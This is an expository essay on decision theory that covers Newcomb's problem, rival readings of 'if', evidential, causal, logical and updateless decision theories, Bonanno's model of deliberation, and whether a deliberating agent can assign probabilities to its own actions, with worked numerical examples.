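# Uncertainty about one's own action and the mapping from actions to outcomes

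## The problem of evaluating actions before one is chosen

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each possible action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome the action might bring (a number for how much the agent wants that outcome) by its probability, and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total.

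The probabilities of outcomes have to depend on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass an exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in either case, so he should not study. He ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. He needs an action-outcome mapping, which assigns an outcome, or an expected utility, to every action he could take, including the ones he will not take.

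The problem arises from the actions the agent does not take. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, and it will return "left". Any reasoning that begins "if it returned right" then starts from a false premise, which the program's code and input rule out as firmly as arithmetic rules out a wrong sum. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how to construct the alternative world "in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't". Adding chance to the world does not remove the difficulty, because the agent still takes one action and has to compare it with others that never occur.

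*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts someone playing a video game with an agent that is part of its world. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. He can ask what any sequence of presses would produce and pick the best. An agent inside its world has no such function, because the world contains the agent and its choice is one of the facts about that world.

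An obvious reply is that the agent does not know which action it will take. While it is deliberating, "left" and "right" are both open as far as it can tell, so neither supposition looks false to it. People seem to deliberate in roughly this condition all the time. It is harder to say whether this ignorance is enough to solve the problem, and a famous puzzle shows why.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). The paper describes a being that has predicted many people's choices and, so far as anyone knows, has never been wrong. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. The being put the million in the opaque box if it predicted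 that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. It made its prediction and set up the boxes before the agent began to choose, and the agent knows all of this.

| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Take a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, about both kinds of chooser. Given that the agent takes one box, the chance of the million is 0.9, which makes an expected $900,000. Given that it takes both, the chance is 0.1, and the expected total is $101,000. So it should take one box. (Any accuracy above 50.05 per cent gives the same ranking, so the problem does not need a miraculous predictor.)

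The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the $1,000,000 is already either in the box or not. If *p* is the probability that it is there, taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

The agent is unsure what the opaque box holds because it is unsure what it will choose, so *p* depends on its act probability for taking one box, *q*, which is the probability it gives to that action while still deciding. The relation is *p* = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). An agent that considers both choices equally likely should give the million a probability of one half. *p* approaches 0.9 as the agent becomes sure that it will take one box, and 0.1 as it becomes sure that it will take both.

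*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out the conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. One is that nothing the agent knows should affect its probability that the prediction is right, given the action it takes. This includes private facts, such as a leaning the agent notices halfway through its deliberation. If that probability is 0.9, it therefore stays at 0.9 however often the agent changes its mind. The agent can be very unsure what is in the box and what it will do, and still be confident about how the box's contents correlate with its action.

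Neal notes that 57 years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. His answer depends on how the predictor works. If it relies on statistical patterns in people's histories and examination results, he would take both boxes. But he argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, so choosers could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice causes the prediction, he would then take one box.

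### Three readings of "if"

Both arguments rely on sentences of the form "if I do *a*, then *o*", and they do not mean the same thing by "if".

The sentence "if I do *a*, then *o*" can be read as a material conditional, which means "either I do not do *a*, or *o*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces this definition to the ancient logician Philo of Megara. On this reading, the sentence is false only when the agent does *a* and *o* does not happen, so every such sentence about an untaken action is true, whatever outcome it names.

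If we read the sentence as a conditional probability, it is about the probability of *o* given *a*, which is the probability of *a* and *o* together divided by the probability of *a*. An agent certain that it will not do *a* gives zero probability to *a*, so the conditional probability is undefined.

The sentence "if the agent does *a*, then *o*" can be read as a counterfactual about what would happen if the agent were to do *a*. In Robert Stalnaker's analysis, it is true when *o* holds in the nearest possible world where the agent does *a*. This reading covers actions the agent doesn't take, but it requires a criterion for which world counts as nearest.

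Suppose the agent is about to take both boxes and the opaque box is empty. As a material conditional, "if I take one box, I will get a million" is true because its antecedent is false, but so is "if I take one box, I will get nothing", which makes this reading unhelpful. For an agent still undecided, the conditional probability of getting a million given taking one box is 0.9. As a counterfactual that keeps the contents of the box fixed, the sentence is false. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* includes a standard pair of sentences that illustrates the difference between the last two readings outside decision theory. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is a reasonable inference from the fact that Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a claim about how history would have gone, and most people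 doubt it.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who did much to establish causal decision theory in 1978, took for granted that deliberation uses counterfactual conditionals. *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* describes this assumption as widespread and contrasts it with ordinary advice, such as "if you add fresh herbs, the sauce will be tastier", where people say "will" rather than "would". Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, defends the reading that looks least promising, the material conditional. It is less odd than it seems, because an agent that has not ruled out *a* can base its belief that "either I do not do *a*, or *o*" on something it knows about *a*. That sentence misleads only when it is true merely because the agent does not do *a*.

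### Four theories of choice

Under evidential decision theory, the agent takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box. The usual objection is that the agent chooses actions that are evidence of good outcomes over actions that cause them. Arbital's example is a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a cat that a vet has certified free of the parasite cannot infect anyone, but the urge to pet it is evidence that one already has the parasite, so the evidential agent does not pet it. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) also notices a "touch of circularity" in the rule when the agent's beliefs are correct, because the action is supposed to depend on an expectation given that action, and the expectation seems to presuppose that the action is already settled. He answers that the agent's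 model exists before the action and causes it, and that the facts may later match the model. This gets the order of events right but does not explain what would make the model correct about an action that nobody ever takes.

Causal decision theory replaces the conditional expectation with the expected utility of the action's causal effects. One way to compute these, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is to draw a diagram of what causes what, cut every arrow leading into the action, set the action by hand, and work out what changes downstream. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is upstream of the action, so the agent takes both boxes. Critics point out that people who take one box leave richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and some add that it may be wise to become disposed beforehand to take one box, even though taking one box is a mistake. Soares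 and Fallenstein object instead that the method requires the action to be a single point in the diagram. In an accurate description of the world, the action arises from a great many transistors or neurons, and it is not obvious where to cut.

Logical decision theory is a family of more recent proposals in which the agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters. If the predictor worked by examining that procedure, the output affects both the prediction and the choice, so the agent takes one box. It also pets the cat. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein stress that the agent imagines changes to the logical output of its algorithm, whereas causal theorists vary only the physical act. The difficulty is that the agent must suppose that a given program returns something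 it does not return. This is a logical impossibility (a counterpossible), and there is no generally accepted method for reasoning from one.

In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent looks for the best policy, a rule giving an action for every observation it might make. It judges policies by its prior beliefs, those it held before learning anything from the observations. The theory's page on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this work first appeared, gives the example of Alice, who threatens to retaliate if Bob steals from her, even though retaliating would harm her too. Once Bob has stolen, retaliating only adds to her losses. Judged beforehand, though, a policy of retaliating may be better for her because it makes Bob unlikely to steal, so an updateless Alice would carry out the threat. The theory overlaps with the logical family. Soares and Fallenstein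 describe Dai's version as combining the choice of policies with the idea of varying an algorithm's output.

### Logical uncertainty

An updateless agent needs to estimate how well its policies would do, which depends partly on what its own algorithm returns. The agent does not yet know this output, because it is making the estimates in order to determine it. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

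A person can be uncertain about the hundreds digit of 347 × 892 even though the two numbers determine it and no further observation of the world is needed. At a glance, a reader can tell that the product ends in 4 and is around 300,000, but without multiplying, they can do little better than assign each possible hundreds digit a probability of one in ten. Once they calculate the product, 309,524, they can assign a probability of 1 to the digit being 5. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the earlier uncertainty because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Demski and Garrabrant list combining logic with probability among the field's open problems.

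Suppose a friend with a calculator has put $100 in an envelope if the hundreds digit of 347 × 892 is odd, and nothing if it is even. Before multiplying, the reader can be certain of both conditional claims without knowing whether the digit is odd or even. After multiplying, the reader knows the digit is odd, and supposing it were even contradicts arithmetic. A deterministic agent with a copy of its own code is in much the same position with respect to its choice. But unlike the multiplication, the agent's calculation includes a step that compares its possible actions, so it needs the conditional claims to finish the calculation.

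### The two questions

An undecided agent may not be able to assign an outcome to each action. The reader with the envelope could assign outcomes to odd and even digits, but only because the story included the friend's rule. An agent that simply doesn't know what it will do has been given no such rule, and it is not clear that it could derive one from its own uncertainty.

An agent that cannot tell what outcome each action would bring might still know that outcome and action vary together. Similarly, a reader who has forgotten whether a friend puts money in an envelope for odd digits or for even ones cannot say what the envelope holds in either case, but still knows that the money depends on the digit. Expressing that relationship as a number, such as a covariance, is a further step.

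## What an undecided agent can know about how outcomes depend on its action

An agent can be unsure what it will do and still know exactly what each action would lead to, in which case it is ready to choose. If it is unsure what the actions would lead to, it still has something to find out. People describe both conditions by saying that they do not know what will happen.

In an example from Bonanno, a hotel guest named Bob wants a hot shower. The right tap is labelled "c" and the left tap has no label. Bob takes the "c" to mean "cold", so he expects hot water from the left tap and cold water from the right. Until he decides, he does not know which tap he will turn or whether he will get hot water, but he can compare what he expects from each tap. If the label had worn off, he would not know which tap gave which temperature, and thinking about what he was going to do would not tell him.

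(Bob is in Italy, where the "c" stands for *caldo*, or hot, so he is wrong about both taps. He has a complete action-outcome mapping all the same. It just happens to be false.)

### Bonanno's model of deliberation

Bonanno argues that material conditionals are enough to model Bob's reasoning while he is undecided. Every material conditional about an untaken action is true, but Bonanno's defence relies on the difference between a sentence being true and an agent believing it.

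The model is a set of possible worlds, each of which specifies the environment (here, how the pipes are connected), the action Bob takes, the outcome and its utility. A fixed function determines the outcome from the environment and the action. With two taps and two ways of connecting the pipes, there are four worlds. Bob considers only two of them possible because he trusts the label.

| World | Plumbing | Tap Bob turns | Water | Possible, as far as Bob knows? |
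|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hot on the right | left | cold | no |
| 2 | hot on the left | left | hot | yes |
| 3 | hot on the left | right | cold | yes |
| 4 | hot on the right | right | hot | no |

Bob believes a sentence when it is true in every world he considers possible. He believes "If I turn the left tap, I get hot water" because it is true in world 2, where he turns the left tap and gets hot water, and trivially true in world 3, where he turns the other tap. He does not believe "If I turn the left tap, I get cold water" because it is false in world 2, though it is also trivially true in world 3. The worlds where Bob turns the other tap do not affect which of these sentences he believes, and Bonanno calls them "an innocuous appendage".

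The method works only if there is a world like world 2 for every action. Bonanno therefore assumes that the agent thinks it might take any of its available actions. He defends this as a description of someone who is still deliberating and has not prejudged the result. He accepts the odd consequence that Bob cannot know that he will choose rationally. Bob already believes that the left tap gives hot water and the right tap cold, and he prefers hot. If he also knew that he would choose rationally, he could work out that he would turn the left tap, and he would no longer consider world 3 possible.

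Once Bob has decided on the left tap, he rules out world 3 anyway. That leaves only world 2, in which every conditional about the right tap is true. He now believes that if he turns the right tap he will get cold water, and also that if he turns it he will get hot water. He couldn't use these beliefs to explain why he was reaching for the left tap.

Bonanno solves this by letting Bob restate what he believed earlier. After the decision, "if I were to turn the right tap, I would get cold water" counts as true if, before the decision, Bob believed the material conditional "if I turn the right tap, I get cold water". On this account, the change from "if I turn" to "if I were to turn" marks only a change in timing. This seems sensible for Bob, because making up his mind taught him nothing new about the plumbing. But it requires that there was a time when he did not know what he would do. An agent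 that could foresee its choice from the start would have no beliefs from such a time to restate.

Silva (2021) reports in *Directional Bias* that there is "almost a consensus" among specialists that the ordinary "if" is not the material conditional, though he disagrees. One of Bonanno's reviewers asked whether a decision maker was supposed to interpret conditionals "in a completely artificial way". Bonanno answers that Bob's own understanding of his sentences does not matter, because the claim is about how much logical machinery a theorist needs to model him. Material conditionals need only sets of worlds, without the ranking by similarity that Stalnaker's counterfactuals require.

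### True conditionals that give bad advice

Some conditionals that a person has good reason to accept would be disastrous to act on, even while the choice is still open. Karolina Krzyżanowska's *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* examines such cases. In one, Charlie can no longer afford the hotels where he and his old friends spend a weekend every year. One of the friends sees him getting attentive service at a Maserati dealership and doesn't know that the employee is Charlie's future son-in-law. The friend reasonably concludes that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he will be able to afford a five-star hotel. If Charlie overheard this and took it as a way to become rich, he would take out an enormous loan for a car.

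Charlie's mistake is unlikely, but a similar one is easier to make in a card game. Both Bonanno and Krzyżanowska discuss a puzzle that Allan Gibbard published in 1981. In Bonanno's version, Pete and Gus each draw one of three cards numbered 1, 2 and 3, and look only at their own. Pete can quit and keep the $1,000 he has already won. If he plays, he doubles his winnings if his card is higher than Gus's and loses everything if it is lower.

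Zack has seen that Gus holds the 2. He doesn't know Pete's card, but he is sure that Pete would not play a card he knew was lower, so he writes a note, "If Pete plays he will win." Jack has seen both cards, and Pete's is the 1. He writes, "If Pete plays he will lose." Neither has made a mistake, but Pete would lose everything if he took Zack's note as advice.

In Bonanno's model, each man believes his own note, and if Pete quits, both notes are true as material conditionals. Both men also consider it possible that Pete plays and possible that he quits, so whether they treat his choice as open doesn't distinguish the good advice from the bad. The men differ in the hand they imagine alongside each action.

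| | If Pete plays | If Pete quits |
|---|---|---|
| What Zack considers possible | Pete holds the 3 and wins | Pete holds the 1 and keeps $1,000 |
| What Jack considers possible | Pete holds the 1 and loses | Pete holds the 1 and keeps $1,000 |

Jack compares two things Pete could do with the same card. Zack compares playing a 3 with quitting on a 1, but playing doesn't change which card Pete has.

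Bonanno also places a condition on the beliefs of an agent making a decision. If the agent considers it possible that it takes one action in an environment, it must also consider it possible that it takes each of the other actions in that environment. The condition does not apply to Zack, who is an observer, but Pete would violate it if he adopted Zack's beliefs, which pair hands with actions, for his own decision. Charlie would violate it too if he imagined himself rich in every world where he buys the car and poor in every world where he does not.

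Krzyżanowska looks for the fault in the reasoning behind the sentence. The philosopher Keith DeRose had suggested that a conditional is useless in deliberation when it depends on reasoning backwards in time, as when Zack reasons from Pete's playing to what Pete must have known beforehand. Krzyżanowska argues that a conditional can be useful despite such reasoning, and useless without it. "If Malcolm wants to have a well-paid job, he should study law" can be good advice even if the speaker reached it by imagining the job and working back to what could have led to it. She also imagines a friend who says that if Felix wears a certain purple suede jacket, he will be able to wear just about anything. This doesn't help Felix if he is still too shy to wear the jacket, yet the friend has not reasoned back to an earlier event, and has only taken wearing the jacket as a sign of how confident Felix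 is.

Her own diagnosis is that useless conditionals depend on an inference to the best explanation of the action. The best explanation of Pete's playing would be that he has the winning card, and the best explanation of Charlie's buying a Maserati would be that he is rich. Such explanations don't help someone deciding whether to act, because they want to know what the action would bring about. But she thinks a conditional can be useful without being causal. "If you get a Golden Retriever, it will be a friendly dog" is good advice, though buying the dog does not make it friendly.

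For Pete, Charlie, Felix and the dog, Krzyżanowska's diagnosis and Bonanno's condition give the same verdicts. (The temperament of Golden Retrievers is a fact about the environment that stays the same whether or not one buys a dog.) This agreement supports Bonanno's claim that the material conditional suffices, but it also shows that the agent must already know the function from environments and actions to outcomes, and which facts to hold fixed when it compares actions. Being undecided keeps the conditionals from becoming trivial but doesn't provide this knowledge.

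### The price of holding the environment fixed

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are part of the environment, so Bonanno's condition does not allow the agent to believe that the box will hold a million if it takes one box and nothing if it takes both. Bonanno intends this because he thinks an agent that regards its choice as free should not treat that choice as evidence about what is already true.

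Krzyżanowska notes, following DeRose, that a one-boxer is arguably like a player who takes Zack's note as advice, but the comparison is not quite fair to the one-boxer. Pete can see his own card, so given everything he knows, his probability of winning if he plays is zero, and an evidential decision theorist in his seat would quit. Charlie likewise knows his own bank balance. Zack's and the friend's conditionals are bad advice partly because the person acting knows more than the speaker. In a genuine Newcomb problem, as the previous section explained, nothing the agent knows about itself weakens the connection between its action and the prediction.

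Bonanno's main argument for the condition is a story about Paul, adapted from an example by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would rather live with them than die. After reviewing his life, he is sure that he is not a psychopath and is inclined to press. A friend then tells him about a study in which every subject later classified as a psychopath had firmly denied being one, while only some of the other subjects had been so sure. Bonanno leaves the proportions as variables, but suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 is a psychopath and that one in ten of the others is as sure as Paul. If Paul treats his own conviction as evidence, his probability of being a psychopath rises to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or about 9 per cent. This scares him enough that he decides not to press.

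The friend reads on and reports that every psychopath in the study chose to press the fake button they were offered. Paul's decision not to press now looks like proof that he is not a psychopath, in which case he ought to press after all. Bonanno finds this circularity "strongly suggestive" that a theory of deliberation should rule out agents treating their own beliefs or actions as evidence.

But the circle depends on Paul inferring from his plan not to press that he is safe, and then using that inference to evaluate pressing. An evidential decision theorist would instead evaluate pressing on the supposition that Paul presses. On that supposition the risk is at least 9 per cent, because every psychopath in the study pressed and only some of the others did. If that risk is too high for Paul, he does not press and has no reason to reconsider. So the story is a problem for an agent that updates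 on its tentative plans and then holds the environment fixed while comparing actions. It is less of a problem for evidential decision theory, which never holds the environment fixed in that way.

### Covariance between action and utility

Bonanno's agent assigns probabilities to environments but not to its own actions. In Bonanno's example, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain genetic disposition. A man who assigns a probability of 0.7 to having the disposition, whether or not he smokes, believes that he has a 70 per cent chance of cancer if he smokes and none if he does not. He can compare the two actions without assigning any probability to his smoking.

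It is disputed whether a deliberating agent can have act probabilities at all. If it can, it can also measure how far its action and its utility vary together. Suppose there are two actions. Let *A* be 1 if the agent takes one of them and 0 if it takes the other, and let *p* be the act probability for *A* = 1. Write *m*₁ for the expected utility given *A* = 1 and *m*₀ for the expected utility given *A* = 0, and let *D* be the difference, *m*₁ − *m*₀. The covariance of *A* and the utility *U* is the expected value of their product minus the product of their expected values:

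Cov(*A*, *U*) = E[*AU*] − E[*A*] × E[*U*]

The expected value of *A* is *p*. The product *AU* equals *U* when *A* = 1 and is zero otherwise, so its expected value is *p* × *m*₁. The expected value of *U* is *p* × *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *m*₀. Therefore

Cov(*A*, *U*) = *p* *m*₁ − *p*(*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) = *p*(1 − *p*)*D*

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) measures how undecided the agent is. It peaks at one quarter when the agent thinks the two actions are equally likely, and it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either. *D* depends on what the agent believes about the world given each action.

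Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 per cent of the time about either choice, and count dollars as utility. The conditional expectation is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking one box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. If *A* = 1 stands for taking one box, *D* is 990,000 − 11,000 = 979,000.

| Probability of taking one box (*p*) | *p*(1 − *p*) | Covariance | *D* |
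|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 244,750 | 979,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 88,110 | 979,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | about 9,692 | 979,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The covariance falls to about a twenty-fifth of its value between the first row and the third because the agent has become more confident that it will take both boxes. The boxes and the predictor are unchanged. If conditional expectations are the right reason for choosing, the agent has exactly as much reason as before to take one box, since an evidential agent compares *m*₁ with *m*₀ and does not use *p*(1 − *p*).

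With two actions, the covariance at least has the same sign as *D*, so an undecided agent that knew only the covariance would know which action had the higher conditional expectation. With three or more actions, the agent can use a separate variable for each action, equal to 1 if it takes that action and 0 otherwise, but the action with the largest covariance may not be the best one. Each variable's covariance with utility is the action's probability multiplied by the amount by which its conditional expectation exceeds the overall expectation. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 6 and 0, and the agent gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.49. The overall expectation is 3.1, so the covariance is 0.069 for the action worth 10 and 1.45 for the action worth 6. An agent that picked the action with the largest covariance would choose the one worth 6, mainly because it already expected to.

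*D* captures something that a single conditional leaves out. Krzyżanowska imagines a guru called Misty who announces that if Tom does not practise headstands every day, he will never learn to levitate. The probability that Tom never levitates, given that he skips his headstands, is 1, so on a purely probabilistic reading the sentence is as acceptable as a conditional can be. A sceptic would reply that Tom won't levitate if he does practise either. Krzyżanowska uses the case to argue that conditionals convey a connection between their two halves. In terms of *D*, the sceptic's point is that the chance of levitating is zero whether or not Tom practises, so the difference is zero.

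A large *D*, however, does not show how the action and the outcome are connected. In the Newcomb example, the 979,000 has two parts. Taking one box instead of two costs $1,000 if the contents of the box are held fixed. It also raises the conditional probability of the million from 0.01 to 0.99, which adds $980,000. A causal decision theorist can accept this arithmetic and still count only the $1,000, which favours taking both boxes. The covariance is large and positive, but the causal effect of taking one box is negative.

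### Actions with probability zero

In the last row of the table the agent is certain that it will take both boxes. Its covariance is zero, which follows directly from the definition because *A* is then a constant. Its conditional expectation for taking one box does not exist, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant write out the division for an action *A* that the agent knows it will not take:

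P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B* and *A*) / P(*A*) = 0/0

Evidential decision theory cannot compare two actions when one of them has no defined value. This failure does not depend on predictors, and it would affect an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note if the agent were certain which one it would take. A zero covariance does not help either, because the covariance is zero both when *D* is zero and the actions are equally good, and when the agent has made up its mind.

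Anyone who has just made a decision gives the rejected action a probability near zero, but this isn't a problem if they compared the actions beforehand. An agent can calculate the $990,000 and $11,000 figures while *p* is 0.5 and still use them after *p* changes. Bonanno's Bob does much the same when he restates his earlier belief about the right-hand tap.

The problem is more serious for an agent that is certain of its action from the beginning. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if a deterministic agent has a sufficiently accurate description of its deterministic world, every action except the one it will take has probability zero in that description. Such an agent could not have made the comparison at any stage. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which is certain of every logical truth, should know its own action if it knows its own source code.

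Some philosophers, including Karl Popper, have treated conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. An agent could then have a conditional expectation given an action to which it assigns probability zero. But its unconditional probabilities would not determine that expectation, so it would need another way to arrive at it.

A simpler remedy is to keep the agent from ever being quite certain. The division is defined at *p* = 0.01, or even at one in a billion. Soares and Fallenstein call this remedy partial and unsatisfactory, because a conditional expectation can be well defined and still misleading, especially for an action the agent hardly ever takes. In the Newcomb table, *D* was the same at 0.01 as at 0.5 only because the problem fixed the predictor's accuracy for both choices in advance. That stipulation, not the remaining 1 per cent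 of doubt, made the figure for taking one box correct.

### Certain dependence with zero covariance

Suppose now that the label has worn off Bob's tap. He knows that one tap gives hot water and the other gives cold, and he thinks it equally likely that the hot one is on the left or the right. Hot water is worth 10 to him and cold water 0. The plumbing is in effect an unknown fair bit, and Bob gets 10 if his action matches it. (This case and its figures are again an illustration.)

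Bob is certain that the temperature depends on which tap he turns, since switching taps would change it however the plumbing is arranged. But his expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for either tap, so *D* is zero, and the covariance is zero for every value of *p*. If he learned that the hot tap was on the left, *D* would be 10 for the left tap, and the covariance at *p* = 0.5 would be 2.5. If he learned that it was on the right, the covariance would be −2.5, and until he learns which is true, these equally likely cases cancel.

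Bob has a one-half chance of hot water whichever tap he chooses, so his action and the utility are independent in his probabilities. Those probabilities would be the same if he knew that both taps ran from one boiler and gave it a one-half chance of being on, even though the temperature would then not depend on the tap. No statistic computed from these probabilities can therefore tell the two situations apart. To do that, one has to ask how much Bob would gain by learning the fact he is missing.

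| What Bob does not know | Value of left tap | Value of right tap | Covariance | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tap is the hot one | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Whether the shared boiler is on | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If Bob learns which tap is hot, he turns it and gets 10 instead of an expected 5. Learning whether the boiler is on doesn't help him choose a tap, so his expectation stays at 5.

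As Bob goes from knowing nothing about the plumbing to knowing it completely, *D* grows and the value of finding out which tap is hot shrinks. If he gives a probability of 0.7 to the hot tap being on the left, the left tap is worth 7 to him and the right tap 3, so *D* is 4. Learning the truth would gain him another 3. Once he is certain, *D* is 10 and finding out would gain him nothing.

Material conditionals do no better than covariance at expressing what Bob knows here. Using them, we would state his knowledge as "either the left tap gives hot water if I turn it and the right tap cold, or the left gives cold and the right hot", but this is true in every world where Bob turns one tap and gets hot or cold water. If he turns the left tap and gets cold water, the second alternative is true, because the material conditional "if I turn the right tap, I get hot water" is true whenever he doesn't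 turn the right tap. The statement is therefore true even when the boiler is off and both taps run cold. Bob can use material conditionals to express a mapping he already knows, but not to express that there is a mapping he has yet to discover. In Bonanno's model, his knowledge that the taps differ is represented only by the function from plumbing and action to outcome, together with the set of plumbings he considers possible.

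Bob also meets every condition that Bonanno sets for deliberation. He thinks he might turn either tap, and he considers both plumbings possible whichever tap he turns. If he became more or less inclined to turn the left tap, each tap would still be worth 5 to him.

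## Whether a deliberating agent can have probabilities for its own actions

The covariance between an agent's action and its utility contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability for its own action. Some philosophers think an agent has no such probability while it is deliberating. The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" for this view. Someone watching Bob at the taps could reasonably say that he is 70 per cent likely to turn the left one. But Bob is deciding which tap to turn, and it would be odd for him to forecast his choice at the same time.

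### Two versions of the claim

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent does not give a probability of zero or one to any of the actions it is choosing among. The strong thesis is that it gives those actions no probability at all.

The weak thesis is close to Bonanno's assumption that a deliberating agent thinks it might take any of its available actions. Bonanno accepted that Bob therefore cannot know that he will choose rationally. Rabinowicz describes the same difficulty in game theory. Game theorists often assume that every player knows that all players, including herself, are rational. If she can also work out which moves are rational, she knows she will not make any of the others. Rabinowicz thinks that for most purposes it is enough for each player to believe that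 everyone *else* is rational.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers Rabinowicz's weak thesis slightly too strong, because an agent can be certain that it will take one of its options, and a probability of zero does not always rule something out. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the share of heads would settle at one half with probability one, but it could still fail to do so. Levi's own weak thesis is that the agent should regard each option as a serious possibility.

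Both theses concern only the choice at hand, and Levi accepts that Bob can predict which tap he will turn tomorrow. Frank Ramsey, who worked out in the 1920s how to measure degrees of belief by bets, took a similar view. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his remark that one can treat one's future action as something to predict, but only "by dissociating one's future self". Neither thesis depends on the logical limits of self-prediction. Those limits affect agents like the man in Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), who does the opposite of any prediction a machine gives him.

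The strong thesis also affects the probabilities of outcomes. If an outcome *E* depends on an action *A* in the agent's probabilities, the ordinary rules of probability imply that

P(*A*) = [P(*E*) − P(*E* | not *A*)] / [P(*E* | *A*) − P(*E* | not *A*)]

Suppose an agent facing a 90 per cent accurate Newcomb predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 to the million being in the box. Its probability for taking one box must then be (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. So an agent that has no probability for taking one box can have none for the million being there either. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, the other main defender of the strong thesis, both accept this.

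### Bets on one's own action

A common way to measure someone's belief is to find out which bets they would accept. If a woman is equally willing to buy or sell a bet that costs $90 and pays $200 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and on this approach that is also her probability. Only the ratio matters, so she should be just as willing to buy or sell a bet that costs $9 and pays $20.

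Spohn argued in 1977 that this breaks down for bets on one's own actions. Suppose Anna can spend the evening swimming, which is worth $6 to her, or reading, which is worth $10. Someone offers to bet with her that she will swim. She can make sure of winning by going swimming, so swimming is now worth $6 plus her net gain from the bet. That is better than reading if the net gain is more than $4. (Anna is an illustration, but the first two bets below use Rabinowicz's figures.)

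| Price | Payment if she swims | Ratio | Net gain | Value of swimming with the bet | Does she take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 0.67 | $5 | $11 | yes |
| $4 | $6 | 0.67 | $2 | $8 | no |
| $95 | $100 | 0.95 | $5 | $11 | yes |
| $1 | $3 | 0.33 | $2 | $8 | no |

Anna will pay $95 for a bet that returns $100 if she swims, but she won't pay $1 for one that returns $3 if she swims. Someone willing to pay $95 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains would gladly pay $1 for one that returns $3. No ratio of price to payoff separates the bets Anna takes from the ones she refuses, so she has no betting rate for swimming. If probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for it.

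Liu and Price make the same point about Ramsey's theory, in which an agent's choices are like a row of switches whose settings reveal its beliefs. A bet on one switch's position adds a reward for setting it that way, but reveals nothing about how likely the agent considers that setting.

Rabinowicz objects that Anna would have to be sure she would go swimming after buying the bet, and betting on an action is not the same as deciding to do it. Suppose she thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance that she would go, and that otherwise she would stay in and read. The first bet then gives her an expected 0.8 × $11 + 0.2 × ($10 − $10) = $8.80, which is less than the $10 she gets by reading without a bet. She could be sure of going if she were certain of her own rationality, but then she would also know which action she was not going to take, contrary to the weak thesis. Spohn can hardly have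 wanted to deny the weak thesis in order to prove the strong one.

Rabinowicz then repairs the argument. Before anyone offers Anna a bet, she thinks she is unlikely to swim. When someone offers her a net gain of $5, she thinks she will probably take the bet and then swim, so the offer changes the probability it was meant to measure.

The repaired argument seems to apply to future actions too. A bet today on whether Anna will swim next month could also give her a reason to swim, but few people would conclude that she can't predict what she will do next month. One can avoid this problem by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, so that it doesn't affect her later motives. This doesn't work if she has to choose the bet and the evening's activity at the same moment, because she has no time to forget.

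Rabinowicz therefore concedes that agents have no betting rates for the actions they are choosing among. He concludes that probabilities and betting rates are different. A probability is the strength of a person's belief, and bets are a good way to measure it only if they don't change the belief.

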